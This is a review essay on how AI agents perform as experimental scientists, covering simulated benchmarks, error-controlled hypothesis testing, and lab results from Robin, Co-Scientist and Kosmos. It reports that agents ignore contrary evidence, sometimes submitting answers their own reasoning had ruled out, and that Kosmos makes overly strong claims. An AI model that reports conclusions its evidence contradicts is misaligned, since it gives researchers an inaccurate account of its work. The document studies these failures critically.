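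Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate across all the scenarios, at 68%, compared with 78 to 85% for the best possible designs. The study's detailed results show that its survival rate varied widely by scenario. It averaged about 79% in the six antenna scenarios, above the 75% that counts as a win, about 70% in six scenarios with a hidden source of radio interference, and about 29% in the two where conditions changed between the exploratory flights and the final test. So the trap did not account for most of the points the best model lost. Selection still lowered survival, as the average rate rose from 64% to 73% when the records included lost drones as well as survivors.

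Few agents could say why their designs worked. Other language models graded the agents' reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7% of sessions, though the graders agreed only moderately, so the exact figure is uncertain. Correct explanations went with better results. Among designs with 75 to 85% survival in the exploratory flights, survival in the final test rose 3 points for those with a correct explanation and fell 4.5 points for the rest. An agent that doesn't know why a design works is more likely to pick one that was lucky in a small batch. It may also abandon a good one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried a lightly armoured antenna, saw 70% survive, and then submitted a design with twice the armour.

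The researchers collected these scores after fixing a leak that had revealed the scenario's name to some agents. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results predate the models that did best on ACED-REPAIR and Causal Discovery Bench. Newer models would probably fall for the antenna trap less often, but nobody has shown this on the same game.

### Enough data and the wrong equations

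Better experiments won't help an agent that can't think of the right explanation. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on 80 simulated systems, such as two populations that compete through hidden food stores. Each model chooses experiments and proposes equations, including any hidden variables, and software fits the coefficients. GPT-6 Astra found equations that accurately predicted behavior under new conditions for 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 for 38, and the other models for 17 to 24 each.

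In 55% of the failures, the agent's experiments had produced good enough data for the software to fit the true equations and predict well when the researchers supplied those equations without their coefficients. In another 37%, this worked only if the fit started from the true coefficients. The data were insufficient in 9%. Ji and colleagues also swapped data between agents, using systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved. GPT-6 Astra's equations still worked in 193 of 210 cases when the software fitted them to data from an agent that had failed, while the failing agents' equations worked in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data.

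This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding, but the tasks differ. In their linear tasks the agent knew the form of the equations, so errors could come mainly from the data. In Unsatz the agent mainly had to discover the form, and the budget allowed at least two and a half times as many experiments as needed. The swap also does not rule out that a more revealing experiment could have led the failing agents to the right equations. Data good enough to fit those equations may not be good enough to suggest them, and the failing agents never had a chance to rethink after seeing GPT-6 Astra's experiments.

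### From simulated worlds to real science

All of these tests use invented systems, and most deliberately remove or scramble what a scientist would know. Causal Discovery Bench uses meaningless names. ACED-REPAIR uses realistic names but assigns the causal roles at random, so an agent that reasons sensibly from knowledge of plants may reach wrong conclusions about the invented greenhouse. This stops models from reciting known facts, and it is a fair test for research where nobody knows the answer. It also stops language models from using background knowledge, which is what they are best at. In a real greenhouse, knowledge of plants would rule out many of the 25 controls before the first experiment, so the scores probably understate how well these models would do on familiar problems.

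Other simplifications make the simulations easier than laboratory work. The agent gets a list of all the controls, the software carries out each experiment exactly as requested, and in most of the tests the researchers have checked that a solution exists within the budget. Causal Discovery Bench has no hidden causes. ACED-REPAIR includes them, but has no measurement errors or effects that develop over time. In a real laboratory, equipment drifts, samples get contaminated, and the important variable may be one that nobody has listed.

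The rankings don't carry over reliably even from one simulation to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did well on Causal Discovery Bench, solved 17 of the 80 systems in Unsatz and tied for last place. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same with algorithms that infer graphs from data. Those that did best on one kind of simulated system often did not on another. GPT-6 Astra is the exception so far. It came first on both ACED-REPAIR and Unsatz and got every task right in one of the Causal Discovery Bench comparisons. This is some evidence of a general skill at experimenting, but it comes from one model and only in simulations.

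The specific weaknesses seem more likely than the scores to carry over to real laboratories. An experimenter who changes A and lets B respond will still measure A's total effect, and one who stops at the first improvement will still miss a second cause. A laboratory can guard against both mistakes with a written protocol, whatever the model's score. To learn how much background knowledge would help, researchers need simulations where it narrows the search without revealing the answer. Chen and colleagues propose these as the next step for ACED-REPAIR.

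## Drawing a causal conclusion from experimental results

An agent that has run good experiments still has to work out what the results mean. A successful repair is weak evidence that it has understood them, since agents in ACED often repaired a system without correctly explaining what was wrong with it.

### How a wrong diagnosis can lead to a cure

Suppose gene A suppresses gene B, and B raises a cell's stress score. Each gene's activity runs from 0 to 1, B = 1 − A, and the stress score is 0.2 + 0.6 × B. In a healthy cell, A is at 0.5, so B is at 0.5 and the score is 0.5. In a sick cell, A is stuck at 0, so B rises to 1 and the score to 0.8. A scientist who looks only at B could wrongly conclude that B itself is stuck at 1, because that would also give a score of 0.8.

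The table shows what four experiments would reveal, if the scientist can force a stuck gene to another level.

| Experiment | Score if A is stuck at 0 | Score if B is stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower B to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Force A to 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Force A to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Forcing A to 1 can show which gene is at fault, but lowering B can't, because it cures the cell whichever gene is at fault. The diagnosis matters if A does anything else in the cell, because a drug aimed at B would leave the other problems caused by a faulty A untreated.

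### Seven models and 60 sick organisms

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues at Relation Therapeutics, 2026) studies this problem using simulated organisms with 20 genes, three outside signals and three measurable traits. Each organism has one hidden fault: a gene locked high, a gene locked low, or a signal that is always on. The agent can block, dampen or boost genes, switch on signals, and see how the traits respond. It can run 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few to spare. All the names are invented, so the agent can't rely on memory.

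The agent must name the faulty part and the type of fault before it can test a treatment, so it can't find a cure by trial and error and then work backwards to a diagnosis. Seven models each worked on 60 organisms, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 420 sessions. A diagnosis with the right part but the wrong type of fault earned half credit. The next table gives average scores on the medium-difficulty organisms.

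| Model | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% |

These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 20 organisms. The 95% interval for Opus's diagnosis score, for example, runs from 31% to 79%. Doing nothing earns a rescue score of 15%, because a few organisms are so close to healthy that noise can make them count as rescued. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4o's treatments achieved nothing. For the four models with rescue scores of 90% or more, the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

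A model can also predict well but diagnose poorly. Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 92% of the traits when the researchers changed two genes at once, but diagnosed only 35% of the faults. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in their simulated crystals. When GPT-5.2 could only observe, it made the right final prediction 92% of the time, but its causal graph had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph's F1 score rose to 0.80.

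A companion paper on the simulator, *LUCA* by Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), includes one complete session. Opus 4.6 blocked the genes in groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal trait, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments, it concluded that gene G012 was locked high. It blocked G012 and every trait returned to normal, but the real fault was that G018 was locked low.

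The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. They included the tip that if a gene is locked high, blocking it should reduce the overactive traits. This is true, but blocking a gene can also reduce an overactive trait when that gene isn't locked high, as with gene B in the example above when A is at fault.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Too little investigation doesn't seem to fully explain the agents' wrong diagnoses. Models that ran more experiments did diagnose better on the whole. But when the researchers compared each model's longer sessions with its own shorter ones, the diagnosis was correct in 26% of the longer sessions and 29% of the shorter ones.

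The evidence needed to identify the fault was also usually available. The researchers knew the wiring of every organism, so they could simulate every possible fault under every available experiment. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial readings. In 39, other faults also fitted, but experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, at least one other fault would have fitted the results of every available experiment. Agents diagnosed 31% of the faults in the group of 14 and 30% in the group of 39, so having to rule out other faults made no visible difference.

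The agents usually saw the evidence they needed to rule out a rival. They chose experiments poorly, since 24% of those they ran before committing to a diagnosis were discriminating, compared with 19% for random choice. But a typical session included around 20 experiments, so the agent saw at least one discriminating result in 91% of sessions on the 43 organisms where experiments could rule out a rival. It then typically ran another 16 experiments. Its diagnosis was right in 30% of these sessions.

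The 91% figure makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were. An experiment counts as discriminating if it separates the true fault from even one rival, and these organisms had 2.3 rivals on average. More importantly, it counts even if only someone who already knows the wiring could use it to tell the two apart. The agents had to infer the wiring from the same experiments, and Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that several different networks can fit the same results.

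In one session, the agent found evidence against its diagnosis but did not use it. It suspected gene G008 and tested it by blocking, dampening and boosting it. All three results were closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would, though none was decisive. Fourteen experiments later, the agent named G008. It then ran an experiment that gave 0.60 where its diagnosis predicted 0.79, but by then it could no longer change its answer. Its treatment worked even though the diagnosis was wrong.

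Faults in signals were harder still. A signal that is always on can look like a gene that is always on. Switching on the suspected signal tells them apart, because nothing changes if it was already on. Agents ran this test in 36 of 56 sessions with such a fault, but only one session earned any credit, for identifying the right signal with the wrong type of fault. A lack of change is easy to overlook unless one has worked out beforehand that it would be decisive.

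### Giving the models more and more help

Gogleva and colleagues tested parts of the task separately to find which step fails. In the simplest test, a model saw two possible faults, the reading each one predicted, and the actual reading, and had to say which fault the result supported. Six of the seven models got all 69 questions right, and DeepSeek V3 got 97%. Most also switched to the right fault when the prompt gave the wrong one as their current belief.

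Models did much worse when the result could not distinguish between the two predictions. On 43 questions where the predictions differed by less than the noise, models recognised this only 30 to 53% of the time. They usually picked whichever prediction was slightly closer to the result.

The researchers then took the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and gave it to all seven models. All but one of the records came from Opus 4.6. In the easiest version, the model also got the two candidate faults and what each predicted for every experiment. In the next, it got the two candidates without the predictions. In the hardest, it had to name the fault without any candidates. The last column gives each model's score from its own investigation of the same organisms.

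| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | Record only | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

Accuracy drops most when the predictions are removed. Guessing would give 50% in the "candidates only" column, and several models barely beat that. So the models can find the decisive result in a long record and compare it with a prediction, but they struggle to work out what result each fault would produce. In the example with genes A and B, they could read the table but would struggle to fill it in. The same drop appeared with records from Qwen 3.5.

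This is the most useful finding in the study, but the models had to answer in about a thousand tokens and couldn't run code, which made it hard to work out the effects of 22 experiments in a network of 20 genes. An agent that could fit a model of the network and simulate each fault might do far better. Qwen's results also don't fit the explanation well. It named the exact fault, out of more than 30 possibilities, in 77% of the records, but did little better than guessing when it had to choose between two. Perhaps models rely on rules of thumb here, or notice which gene the original agent kept returning to.

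The last two columns show that poor experiments also contribute to the low scores. GPT-4o went from 9% to 37% when it could read Opus's record instead of its own. All of these models are several releases old. The team has fixed problems in the simulator since collecting the results, so a new run could give different numbers.

### Testing the cause in both directions

Agents identified the true cause in 71% of sessions in which they both raised and lowered it, 4% in which they changed it in only one direction, and 0% in which they never changed it. The pattern held for all seven models.

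This could help because only one direction may distinguish between two explanations. In the table for genes A and B, forcing A down changes nothing under either explanation, but forcing it up gives a different result under each. Someone who doesn't know which direction is informative should try both.

But the agents chose which genes to test in both directions, and they may have chosen the ones they already suspected. Suppose that in 28 of 100 sessions, an agent settles on the right gene early, tests it in both directions out of habit, and names it. In 11 others, it tests the right gene in both directions while suspecting a different one, and names the wrong gene. It would be right in 28 of the 39 sessions with both tests, or 72%, and in none of the other 61. These results would nearly match the observed pattern, even though the second test never affected the agent's answer.

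Comparing models gives some reason to doubt that testing in both directions improves diagnosis. DeepSeek V3 tested 43% of its targets in both directions and Opus 4.6 only 20%, yet across all 60 organisms Opus was right 53% of the time and DeepSeek 22%. An experiment could settle the question by telling a random half of the agents to test every target in both directions and checking whether they diagnose better than the rest. Gogleva and colleagues report no such experiment.

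### An audit of agents' written reasoning

Similar failures may be common outside invented organisms. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. The tasks included simulating molecules, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds.

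The main findings are that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (the written records of their runs) and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%. These percentages come from a sample of several hundred traces, not from all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgment, and linked related steps. A program then searched for patterns and counted a piece of evidence as ignored if it had no link to anything later.

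In one case, Claude was trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum. It compared the real spectrum with a simulated one, found six hydrogen atoms where there should have been three, and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester, reasoning that simulations can have errors. In another case, a tool returned 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, but the agent kept guessing without using the list.

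The percentages are harder to interpret, partly because a trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused. If an agent fails to use 5% of its results, a trace with 10 results has a 40% chance of containing an unused one, and a trace with 30 has a 79% chance. This may be why Claude, which made the most tool calls and performed best, "ignored evidence" in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files. The labelling model was also instructed to leave out uncertain links, which makes evidence look ignored more often.

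The 26% is the share of all traces in which an agent revised a refuted belief. Others have cited it as the share of refuted beliefs that agents revised, but the total includes traces in which the agent's first idea was right and there was nothing to revise. A fairer comparison is with traces that contain a contradiction the agent never resolved. For Claude, 41% of traces contained a revision and 23% an unresolved contradiction. For GPT-4o, 21% contained a revision and 24% an unresolved contradiction. That is still a bad record, but it doesn't show that agents almost never change their minds. Small differences between figures mean little, because the text and table in the paper's appendix give different numbers for some patterns.

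Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 96% of them. They seem to have judged the labels and links that Claude produced, so their agreement is weaker evidence about whether it missed any links. Even perfect labels would describe only what an agent wrote, and a model can use a result without mentioning it or mention a result that had no influence on its answer. Testing whether a result mattered requires changing it and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The tests with and without predictions come closer to this, because they vary what the model knows and score its answer instead of inferring its reasoning from what it wrote.

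Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix these failures. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But both scaffolds they tested were basic, and neither made the agent track its hypotheses or control its error rate. Two other systems are designed to do this.

### A register of hypotheses and beliefs

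In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An AI agent has to enter each hypothesis in a register, with a testable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It may call a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, and refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it has to shelve the hypothesis and say why. Nobody can delete an entry, so a person can later see which evidence changed each probability.

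The researchers tried this with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. One hypothesis about electronic structure, which sounded plausible from textbooks, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent replaced it with a refined version, which fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Without the register, a reader would have to reconstruct this history from a long log.

In three runs with the protocol, the agent followed a piece of evidence with a change of belief 78% of the time. In three runs with an ordinary planning scaffold, it never recorded a change of belief, but that scaffold had nowhere to record one, so the comparison provides little evidence about reasoning. The researchers did not test whether the protocol makes conclusions more likely to be true, although the agent did check its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined.

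The weak point of a register is that the agent itself decides how far to move each belief and whether its evidence is sound. In the study, the probability of one hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, that change is right if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely under the alternatives as under the hypothesis. Judging this requires knowing what each explanation predicts, and the models failed at that step on the simulated organisms. A register would stop an agent from forgetting that three results counted against G008, but only if the agent had noticed that they did.

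Agents may also test hypotheses less rigorously when they already rate them highly. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already past the level for "supported". The high ratings may have been justified, or the agent may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough. It would help to make the agent write down what each rival hypothesis predicts before it runs an experiment, and to have a separate program or person check those predictions.

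The protocol also needs a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of them.

### POPPER and the arithmetic of repeated tests

An agent can run test after test until one supports its idea. Researchers usually judge a test by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If an agent runs ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) worry that agents make such selective analyses very easy to produce, and argue that agents should look for ways a claim could fail.

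POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, does this with a limit on the error rate. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. For a claim such as "this gene regulates that protein", there is a null hypothesis that it doesn't. One agent thinks of something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of it. A second model checks that the test is relevant, and another agent runs it and reports a p-value. POPPER then turns the p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A simple version of the formula is

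e = 0.5 / √p

POPPER converts the p-value p from each test into an e-value, 0.5/√p. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value averages exactly 1. Multiplying the e-values is like starting with one dollar and staking everything you have on a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, you can't expect to make money, and your chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. POPPER therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 20, which keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%.

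| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 28.0 |

After the third test the product is about 28, so the agent can stop and reject the null hypothesis. It could also have stopped earlier or gone on longer without raising the error rate. The drawback is that each test counts for less than usual. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20, and a test with p = 1 halves the product.

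The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the null hypothesis is true, there must be no real effect in any of the tests either.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has seen so far. The agent can't choose a test after looking at the data for it, and the model can't have learned the results in training.
- The decision to stop can depend only on the evidence collected up to that point.

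POPPER shows the designing agent only the names and descriptions of the data columns, which helps with the second assumption. But the p-value is still reliable only if the analysis suits the data. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 detected outliers in its data, ran an unsuitable regression anyway and reported a false discovery.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with a permitted error rate of 10%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it wrongly accepted 8 to 10% of false hypotheses in three sets of problems, and correctly accepted 58 to 64% of true ones. Without the relevance check, the error rate rose to between 13 and 34%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78% on one set, because the theorem's limit on errors doesn't hold when the model breaks its assumptions. In an analysis of 128 failures, the most common problem was misreading a p-value.

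For causal claims, the first assumption is the hardest to meet. The supplement in the earlier example does nothing but is popular with people who exercise. Suppose 70 of 100 users and 30 of 100 non-users feel better. The p-value for this difference is about 0.000000015, which gives an e-value of about 4,000. POPPER would pass its threshold of 20 after one test and accept the false claim that the supplement works. The arithmetic is correct, but "the supplement has no effect" doesn't imply "users and non-users feel equally well".

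To test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2, POPPER checked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues. Such a correlation could easily arise just because some tissues contain more immune cells. The reported error rates don't account for such confounding, because the researchers made their false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which removes confounding along with every other association. POPPER is therefore a good way to control the error from repeated testing once each test is known to bear on the causal claim, for example because it comes from a randomised experiment.

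Even then, most of the hypotheses an agent accepts can be false if it tests many false ones. Suppose it tests 1,000, of which 50 are true, with a 5% error rate and a 60% chance of detecting a true one. It will accept 30 true hypotheses and up to 48 false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, which here would raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000, or using a less strict method that limits the share of false discoveries.

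## Findings from agents working with real laboratories

Real laboratories don't have the known correct answers that came with the simulated organisms and greenhouses, but whether cells respond to a drug doesn't depend on what an agent has written about them. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) argues that a laboratory test therefore checks a claim from outside the system that produced it. How much the test establishes depends on what the laboratory changed and what it compared the result with.

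### Who did what

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse that proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the results. Google's Co-Scientist has agents propose, criticise and rewrite hypotheses in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of its hypotheses on leukaemia, liver scarring and bacterial genetics. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, looks for findings in existing data, and Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present seven in *Kosmos*. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast in a loop with an automated laboratory.

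| | Robin | Co-Scientist (leukaemia) | Kosmos | Chalmers yeast laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People name the disease | People set the goal and criteria | People set the goal and supply data | Agent, within priorities people set |
| Hypothesis | Agent | Agent, then experts choose | Agent | Agent |
| Experiment | People | People | No new one | Automated laboratory |
| Analysis | Agent, with prompts from people | People | Agent | Agent |
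| Judging the result | Agent and people | People | People | Agent, with people judging wider significance |

Ghareeb and colleagues credit Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of their preprint. People still made decisions that could change the outcome. They replaced the material Robin had proposed for the cells to digest, turned its outline into a working protocol and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. The analysis agent also relied heavily on prompts written by experts.

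*LabApprentice* (2026) reverses these roles. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments, operated the bench and labelled every criterion for judging the runs. A developer who calls a system autonomous may therefore mean either that it designs the experiments or that it controls the equipment.

### A glaucoma drug for another eye disease

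Dry age-related macular degeneration damages central vision. Robin searched 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease and chose one in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina. These cells swallow and break down debris, a process called phagocytosis, but do so less well in people with the disease. Robin suggested looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis, then used about 400 papers to rank 30 existing compounds.

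People tested the top five drugs. They treated retinal cells with a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells got only the solvent. One drug, Y-27632, increased uptake by blocking enzymes called ROCK. In a second round of ten drugs, another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, increased uptake even more. Uptake with ripasudil was 7.5 times the control level in the agent's analysis but 1.75 times in a human analysis.

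That is a large disagreement about a simple quantity. The analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells, and those decisions can change the result. Robin can run the analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces random differences but doesn't correct a mistake repeated in every run. Later accounts of the study put the agent's figure at 1.89, close to the human one. All of these figures are evidence that the drug affects cells in a dish.

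The evidence about the mechanism is much weaker. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers measured gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, was three times as active as in untreated cells, with an adjusted p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³. Chance can't explain that, but at least three causal stories can:

- The drug activates the pump, which helps the cell swallow more.
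- The cell swallows more and then needs to pump out more fat.
- The drug affects swallowing and the pump separately.

Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might change gene activity in the same way. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that researchers later found the same rise in ABCA1 with ripasudil. But ripasudil blocks the same enzymes, so this result also fits all three explanations. Switching off ABCA1 before giving the drug would be more informative. If phagocytosis still increased, the drug would not be working through ABCA1.

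The beads are also a substitute for the debris in a real eye. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) mention a later test in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and are closer to the cells in a real eye. Trials in patients would be needed to show whether more phagocytosis saves sight.

### Was ripasudil a new idea?

The abstract of the Robin preprint claims that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. The discussion claims only that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Researchers had already suggested such drugs for the wet form, and Robin's own search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors.

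Robin's contribution was to combine known facts into a treatment proposal that other work had come close to making. A 2020 paper, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, studied the same drug in the same kind of cell and discussed macular degeneration as a reason for the study. *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor* linked ROCK inhibition to the process that breaks down swallowed material, also in the context of macular degeneration.

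Its developers don't claim much more than that. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, they accept that the finding is not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. But they argue that the idea would have been very hard to reach without their agents. The best evidence Ghareeb and colleagues offer is how long it has taken to find new uses for existing drugs. Ketamine gained a new medical use 22 years after the key insight was published, and for other drugs the delay was five to thirteen years. If useful connections go unnoticed for that long, a system that finds them faster is valuable even when each one looks obvious afterwards. But these connections all turned out well, and the literature must also contain many plausible ones that would fail.

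### One compound and five kinds of cell

For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked drugs and chose five to test. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three from the new list, and one, KIRA6, was active.

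Four of the eight drugs that Gottweis and colleagues tested on leukaemia cells had little or no effect on the cells. This contradicts a figure caption in their paper, which states that laboratory experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses.

The next table shows the concentration of KIRA6 that halved cell growth. A lower concentration means a stronger effect. The researchers repeated each measurement in three independent experiments.

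| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) | Compared with the control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control, no leukaemia) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | about 5 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | about 10 times less sensitive |

The researchers emphasise the large, 18-fold gap in KG-1a cells. But in two of the four leukaemia lines, the dose needed to halve growth would harm the control cells more than the cancer. Cell lines differ in sensitivity to most drugs, so the most sensitive of four can easily look like a special target.

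The drug KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, and Gottweis and colleagues suggest that primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells depend most on this protein. Their evidence is one cell line that responded strongly. KIRA6 may also act on other proteins, so a test of the mechanism would remove IRE1α from KG-1a cells and see whether the drug still harms them.

Another of the drugs shows that results in a dish may not carry over to patients. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked on leukaemia cells at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, but an earlier trial had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to new patients instead, which would need its own trial.

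Four hits out of eight is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If oncologists working without the system picked an active drug 40% of the time, they would still get at least four hits in 41% of sets of eight picks. The study has no comparison group of this kind, and experts had already filtered the system's suggestions, so the hit rate partly reflects their judgment.

The liver study had a similar result. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist recommended reduced scarring in organoids, small three-dimensional tissue cultures grown from human cells. Thakur reports that the researchers tested 25 drugs in all. Only three came from Co-Scientist, so even a comparison with the other 22 would be rough.

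### An answer that researchers already had

The bacterial case tested only Co-Scientist's hypothesis. Microbiologists had worked out how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between distant species. Before publishing the answer, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs, which was that the DNA pieces use the tails of many different viruses to get into new hosts.

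This is good evidence that the system can produce a correct and specific explanation without having read the finished paper. All the causal evidence came from the group's own experiments. The people who wrote the question also knew it had an interesting answer, which a scientist starting a project does not know.

A broader test gave weaker evidence for Co-Scientist. Experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and 11 goals are too few to show that such a small difference is real. Gottweis and colleagues also say the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

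### What experts made of Kosmos

Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours, and in an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check each one, without showing them the code or paper it was based on. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
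|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The sample had only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It is still probably lower than the accuracy for data analysis. This fits the results from the simulated organisms, where agents handled evidence better than they explained it. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically important ones. Independent evaluators also noticed that it makes overly strong claims.

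An average report contains 75 to 100 claims. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, between 15 and 21 of them would be wrong, and no automated method can reliably identify the errors. Research groups estimated that the findings from one run would have taken them about six months to produce. A fair measure of the time saved would subtract the time experts spend checking the findings, which that estimate doesn't account for.

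Two of the seven findings show what kind of causal evidence such a system can produce. One concerns heart scarring and SOD2, an antioxidant protein. People gave Kosmos the data and told it to use Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. It found that people with variants that raise SOD2 in the blood had less sign of scarring on heart scans. Kosmos estimated the effect at −0.231, compared with −0.258 in a human analysis. Each analysis flagged 32 proteins, and 31 of them were the same.

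The agreement shows that Kosmos carried out the method competently, although one step failed because of how the data stored very small p-values, and Kosmos switched to another technique instead of fixing it. The agreement doesn't show that SOD2 protects the heart, because both analyses would be wrong in the same way if the variants affected the heart by some other route. Kosmos also proposed that a variant disrupts a binding site for a small RNA molecule, but current databases list no predicted site there. Laboratory tests were still under way when the paper came out. The paper's heading calls SOD2 a "driver" of scarring, which is the opposite of what the estimate suggests.

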